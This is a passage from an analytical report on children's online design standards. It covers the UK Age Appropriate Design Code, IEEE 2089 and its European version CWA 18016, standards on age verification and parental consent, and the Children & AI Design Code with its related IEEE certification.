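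UK data protection law lets the ICO approve schemes that certify compliance, and a company can use a certificate from an approved scheme as evidence that it complies. In 2021 the ICO approved the criteria of the Age Appropriate Design Certification Scheme, which assesses services against the Code. A certificate for IEEE 2089 does not have the same status as one from an ICO-approved scheme.

### Has the Code changed anything?

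Much of the available evidence comes from the regulator. In its 2023 evaluation, the ICO found that some large platforms had made their services more suitable for children, often beyond the UK. In April 2024 it began scrutinising services more closely, mainly social media and video platforms. The ICO's *Children's code strategy progress update* (2025) reports that 11 social media platforms had made positive changes since then, and that improvements had affected more than three million child users by October 2025. It credits the ICO's own interventions with benefiting at least one million children in the UK.

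These figures are decent evidence that companies changed their products, but weaker evidence of how the changes affected children. They count the users a change reached but don't measure whether those users had fewer unwanted contacts or slept better. The ICO was also assessing its own work. The Online Safety Act, a broader law enforced by the communications regulator Ofcom, was taking effect over the same period, so it is hard to say whether the Act or the code prompted a given change. Comparing the UK with countries that have no such code would be of limited help, because platforms often make the same changes elsewhere.

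Fines give a rough idea of how seriously companies need to take the Code. Mondaq's *The ICO rates the top ten most popular mobile games* cites two ICO fines from February 2026 for children's privacy failures, one of £14.47 million against Reddit and one against MediaLab, which owns the image-sharing site Imgur. The ICO issues such fines under data protection law because the Code has no penalties of its own. These two came more than four years after the adaptation period ended, which is slow for a regulator that calls children's data a priority.

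In *More scrutiny for platforms under UK privacy watchdog's work to guard children*, Howse (2026) reported in August that the ICO had extended the programme by six months and planned to publish findings on its impact this winter.

### Objections to the Code

Critics object that the duties are vague. A company has to decide what counts as a "compelling reason" or as detrimental to a child's wellbeing, and it may learn that it was wrong only when the regulator investigates. ICO (2021) lends this some support, reporting two months before the deadline that smaller organisations and design companies needed more help and that designers wanted practical tools and templates. The ICO replies that a code covering everything from talking teddy bears to search engines has to be flexible, and it has published sample impact assessments for a shop, a game and a toy.

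IEEE 2089 sets out who should do age appropriate design work, in what steps and with what records, which the Code mostly leaves open. But companies choose their own risk thresholds under the standard, so it will give little help to a team that can't tell whether a risk is acceptable under the Code.

A second worry is that the Code pushes companies towards checking everyone's age. A service can avoid this by protecting all its users, but it would then have to switch off profiling for adults by default, and a company that depends on targeted advertising may prefer to find out which users are children. The ICO acknowledges a "tension" between age checks and data protection. It advises against making identity documents the only option unless the risks justify it, and it bars companies from reusing the data for other purposes, such as birthday offers. These limits are sensible, but the pressure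 is growing, and Howse reports that the ICO is considering further intervention on age checks. IEEE 2089 has the same weakness because it offers companies the same choice.

The most serious legal challenge has been to California's version, a 2022 law modelled on the UK Code. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued on free-speech grounds, and a federal court blocked the law in September 2023. In August 2024 an appeals court kept the block on the requirement that companies assess and report whether their services might expose children to harmful content, finding that it probably forced them to express opinions. It lifted the rest of the block and told the lower court to reconsider. In March 2025 the lower court blocked the whole law again, and California appealed. The state argues that the law regulates what companies do with children's data, not what anyone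 may say.

Those rulings have no force in the UK, but they matter for IEEE 2089 because IEEE offers the standard worldwide. Under Clause 7, companies assess and record their effects on children, much as California tried to require. Companies can do this voluntarily without raising a free-speech problem, but an American state that made the standard compulsory could expect a similar lawsuit.

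## Certification, European adoption and the later standards on age verification and AI

IEEE 2089 is voluntary, so its influence depends on who adopts it. So far, the adopters have mostly been other standards bodies and the people who wrote it. CEN and CENELEC published a European version in 2023. IEEE has since added a standard on age verification, started three related projects and opened two certification schemes. There is much less evidence that companies use the 2021 standard.

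### The European version

CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, adapted the IEEE text under licence and published it on 14 September 2023 as CWA 18016. CEN-CENELEC's *New CWA 18016 provides a practical framework for children's protection and well-being* (2023) describes it as a joint publication with IEEE.

A CWA is a workshop agreement, which ranks well below a European standard. CEN-CENELEC's procedural guide, *CEN and/or CENELEC Workshop Agreements* (2024), describes a document that interested parties can produce quickly to meet an immediate need, and that may later lead to a full standard. CEN and CENELEC warn that the agreement "can in no way be held as being an official standard". CEN also says a workshop "cannot deal with safety aspects", which is odd given that this text lists children's safety among its aims, though CEN may mean product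 safety.

Thirteen organisations and four individuals approved the agreement. Kidron, Michael and Karachalios signed for their organisations, and another IEEE SA representative chaired the workshop. European children's rights groups, academics, lawyers and a company that certifies age checks also approved it, but no large platform did. The agreement is weak evidence of independent European approval because several of the standard's original backers helped to approve it.

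5Rights Foundation's *CEN-CENELEC adopts key guidance for companies to design for children* lists more detail on risk assessment and minimum standards for age assurance as the two main additions. The agreement uses the OECD's risk categories, which cover harmful content, contact and conduct, consumer risks, and wider risks involving privacy, health and advanced technology.

The agreement has ten minimum standards for age assurance. For example, a service should let users challenge a wrong result, use age assurance data for nothing else, and avoid shutting children out of news, health or education services. Where the law requires age verification or the context is risky for children, a service should not rely only on what users say about themselves. The text introduces all ten with "should", which usually marks a recommendation, so the term "minimum standards" overstates how binding they are.

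### What the EU's 2025 guidelines cite

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms open to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. The European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025) set out the measures the Commission will use as a benchmark when it enforces that duty. Four footnotes cite CWA 18016, as one of several codes and standards a platform might follow, as a source on age appropriate design, as a tool for assessing effects on children's rights, and as a source on the meaning of age estimation. None of the four mentions IEEE 2089.

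This is the framework's most significant official recognition, though it is modest. The agreement appears alongside documents from the Dutch government, UNICEF and others, and the European Commission does not require anyone to use it. Even following the guidelines in full does not guarantee that a platform complies with the law.

The guidelines are also more specific than the text they cite. In the invented messaging app example, the team had to decide for itself how much lost sleep was tolerable. The Commission says streaks should be off by default for minors and push notifications should always be off during core sleep hours. It also expects platforms to review their risks at least once a year, make the review available to regulators and publish the outcome. Organisations following IEEE 2089 need only consider publishing.

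The 5Rights Foundation wants the European Commission to order a full European standard on age appropriate design. Estonia's catalogue entry for the CEN and CENELEC agreement does not link it to any EU directive or regulation. Albania's standards body opened a project on the agreement in November 2025.

### Age verification: IEEE 2089.1

Under IEEE 2089, services should use age assurance in proportion to risk, but the standard has no method for measuring how good an age check is. IEEE 2089.1-2024 provides one. According to IEEE (2024), the Standards Board authorised the project in September 2021 and approved the text in March 2024, and IEEE published it that May. A correction to some faulty references and figures is under way.

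Iain Corby, who chaired the working group, has also been executive director of the Age Verification Providers Association, the trade body for companies that supply age checks. The association's *IEEE 2089.1* describes the group as industry experts from around the world, while 5Rights says that it led and co-developed the standard, and both accounts could be true.

In the process the association describes, a service starts with the law wherever it operates, then chooses a method, runs the check and measures how much assurance the check gives, while protecting users' privacy and data. The same measure applies to methods as different as scanning a passport and estimating age from a face. The standard costs $77, or $62 for IEEE members, whereas IEEE 2089 is free.

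IEEE certifies age-checking systems against six indicators: accuracy, frequency of assurance, counter-fraud measures, authenticity, frequency of authenticity, and birth-date verification. Accuracy alone would be a poor guide, because a system might correctly determine an adult's age when she opens an account but fail to detect that her 12-year-old brother uses it every evening.

The Age Check Certification Scheme, a UK company, offers the certification with IEEE. In the 5Rights Foundation's announcement, *Age checking systems can now be certified against 5Rights-led technical standard*, the company's managing director, Tony Allen, calls the standard detailed and practical. He is well placed to judge, but his company also sells the service. The announcement does not name any certified system. A certificate would cover only the age check, so an app with a certified age check could still breach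 most of IEEE 2089.

### Terms and parental consent

Two further projects deal with subjects that the 2021 text covers only in general terms. Sarah Pinnock chairs P2089.2, the project on terms and conditions. IEEE plans clauses on age appropriate content, data sharing, AI access to data, transparency and addiction to online services.

Corby chairs P2089.3, the *Standard for Online Parental Consent*, which IEEE authorised on 11 December 2024. Its scope sets out four levels of confidence (asserted, standard, enhanced and strict). These include confidence that the adult has legal responsibility for the child, which a service can't establish just by checking that the adult is over 18. The scale may well follow the approach to age checks in IEEE 2089.1, since Corby chaired both groups. IEEE still lists both texts as active projects, so no company can conform to either yet.

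### The Children & AI Design Code

The most ambitious addition, a voluntary code for AI systems that affect children, began outside IEEE. 5Rights published it in March 2025, and Kidron launched it at a forum on democracy and AI, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Reclaiming AI for the next generation*. Contributors included Hessami, two IEEE SA directors and a former UK deputy information commissioner. In 2022, 5Rights had published a shorter, four-step process for overseeing AI, according to its evidence to the UK Parliament.

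5Rights Foundation's *Children & AI Design Code* covers an AI system if its training data includes children's data, if it shapes a service children use, if children are likely to encounter it, if its outputs affect them, or if it influences adults' decisions about them. Software that predicts pupils' academic potential is therefore covered even if no pupil ever sees it. The AI Code concentrates on everyday risks: unfair decisions, harmful content, loss of privacy, weak security, and "capture", meaning designs that hold a child's attention or encourage attachment to a machine. It leaves aside catastrophic risks from AI.

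Organisations must judge each system against nine criteria. It should be developmentally appropriate, lawful, safe, fair, reliable, transparent and accountable, offer redress, and uphold children's rights. The process has nine stages, which a team can revisit in any order. The AI Code illustrates the data stage with an app that writes training programmes for football coaches. That example, extended with some invented details, shows how the other stages would work.

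In the preparation stage, the company puts a senior executive in charge and assembles a team with expertise in AI risk, testing, data and child development. A small firm can combine roles or hire outsiders, but it can't use a lack of resources as an excuse.

Next, the company states what it intends the app to do. "Help coaches plan sessions" would be too vague if the app will also rank children for selection. The team rates the risk of failing each criterion and asks whether a simpler tool, perhaps a fixed library of drills, would do. If the risk remains too high, the company must change the plan or abandon it.

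The data stage covers all the data used to build, train and run the system. Data mainly from teenage boys at elite academies could lead the app to set training that is too harsh for younger children. The company must check that its data is complete, balanced, unbiased, accurate, traceable and lawful. If the data creates risks that the company can't sufficiently reduce, it must not build the system.

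During development, the team examines what the model is optimising for. An app that rewards faster sprint times every week, for example, might push a 12-year-old towards injury. The team should fix this mainly by changing the design, since warnings can only supplement a safe design. It should then test again, and can use simulated children where a test might harm real ones.

Before deployment, the executive in charge writes a launch report that includes the remaining risks and any disagreements within the team. The company's leaders approve it or send the project back. A limited trial needs their oversight too, with another review before the full launch.

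Monitoring continues for as long as the app is in use. The company needs a way for people to override the system or shut it down, and it must report serious incidents to the relevant authorities. For high-risk systems, monitoring must include independent assessment.

The transparency stage requires the company to explain the app and its remaining risks to children, parents and outside experts. Publishing large amounts of data that only specialists can analyse does not meet this requirement. The redress stage allows children to complain without a parent's consent, and adults to complain for them without opening an account. If one complaint reveals a general fault, the company must fix it for every user.

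The last stage is retiring the system, which the company plans from the start. The company decides what would trigger a shutdown, considers how it would affect children, and warns other firms that rely on the system.

### What the AI Code adds to the 2021 standard

Teams following IEEE 2089 already have to consider algorithms that change as they learn, along with their suppliers and the eventual shutdown of a service. The AI Code adds detailed checks on training data, questions about what a model optimises for, and a formal decision on whether to launch. It also covers children who never use the system but are affected by a decision someone makes with it.

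The AI Code is also stricter on small companies. IEEE 2089 scales investment in moderation to a service's size and risks, whereas the AI Code bases its requirements only on the risk to children. A start-up with an image generator must guard against child sexual abuse images as thoroughly as a large company must.

The requirement on suppliers may be the hardest to meet. Many AI products run on a general-purpose model from another company, and their developers can't inspect the model's training data. The 5Rights Foundation acknowledges this difficulty but says that a system is unlikely to conform if the models or data beneath it do not. A developer may use only data sets whose supply chain it can audit or whose supplier's assurances it can trust. A strict reading of this requirement would rule out a great many products, but a loose one would let a developer rely on a supplier's word, so I think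 a formal standard will have to say what counts as adequate assurance.

The AI Code also shares a weakness with IEEE 2089, in that each company still rates its own risks without a common scale. Independent assessment of high-risk systems after launch is an improvement, but before launch the code describes using outside experts only as something that "may be appropriate".

### P2089.4: turning the AI Code into a standard

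IEEE authorised P2089.4 on 10 December 2025. IEEE's *Standard for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Impacting Children* says the project builds on IEEE 2089 and takes the AI Code "as a foundation". Its planned scope follows the same nine stages and is not specific to any type of AI or organisation using it. IEEE's Society on Social Implications of Technology leads the work, with the committee behind IEEE 2089 as joint sponsor.

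Beckett LeClair chairs the working group, but IEEE's project page does not give LeClair's employer. Affiliations will matter here, as they did in 2021, because the group starts from a text that an advocacy organisation wrote. The group can still change that text before the ballot. P2089.4 is unfinished, so any claim that a product meets it would be premature.

### Certification of AI products for children

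IEEE already offers a certification for AI products that children use. It belongs to CertifAIEd, IEEE's wider programme for assessing the ethics of AI systems. The brochure, IEEE's *Responsible AI for Children*, says that the scheme draws on IEEE 2089 and IEEE 7000. That makes explicit a connection that the 2021 standard left unacknowledged. The assessment has six areas:

| Area | What it covers |
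|---|---|
| Governance | Roles, resources, policies, suppliers, transparency, commitment from top management |
| Context exploration | How and where people use the product, and who has a stake in it |
| Risk analysis and value elicitation | Age assurance, common hazards, opportunities, involvement of stakeholders |
| System and service design specification | Description of the system, requirements, published terms |
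| Implementation | Risk mitigation, basic and community features, privacy |
| Post-implementation | Testing, monitoring, updates, retirement |

These areas overlap substantially with IEEE 2089, but a certificate would not necessarily show full conformance with the standard's nine clauses. IEEE also describes the assessment as a foundation for "potential certification", so a company could complete it without earning a certificate.

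Neither the brochure nor the programme's web page lists a certified product. A buyer could look for one in IEEE's paid registry of products assessed under CertifAIEd, though a listing may record an assessment that falls short of full certification. The City of Vienna says that it had a programme certified, but IEEE presents this as a testimonial for CertifAIEd in general, with no mention of the children's scheme.

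### Is anyone using IEEE 2089?

Michael calls the AI certification "not optional" on the IEEE page, although it is voluntary and she chaired the group that wrote one of the standards behind it. According to the IEEE brochure, UNICEF, the UN children's agency, referred to IEEE 2089 and CertifAIEd in its December 2025 guidance on AI and children. UNICEF's reference is better evidence than Michael's endorsement because UNICEF did not write the standard, but it doesn't show that a company has changed anything.

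There is little evidence of the standard's use. In a January 2022 article for the Joan Ganz Cooney Center, 5Rights urged all companies to adopt it and report their experiences. No later announcement from 5Rights or IEEE described here names a company that has applied all nine clauses. IEEE's *Enabling Trustworthy Digital Experiences for Children* cites a series of case study reports as examples of turning principles into good practice. Such examples can help a design team, but they are not audits against IEEE 2089.

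Some companies may be using the standard without saying so, since they are not required to tell IEEE. The lack of named users is therefore only weak evidence that nobody uses it, but it leaves parents and regulators with little information about which services follow the standard.

There also appears to be no published study of whether IEEE 2089 changes products or improves children's experiences. In a fairly simple first test, researchers could count the features that prolong use before and after a company applies the standard, much as Chen and colleagues did. Finding out whether children sleep better or receive fewer unwanted messages would take longer and require a comparison group and a company willing to let outsiders see its data.
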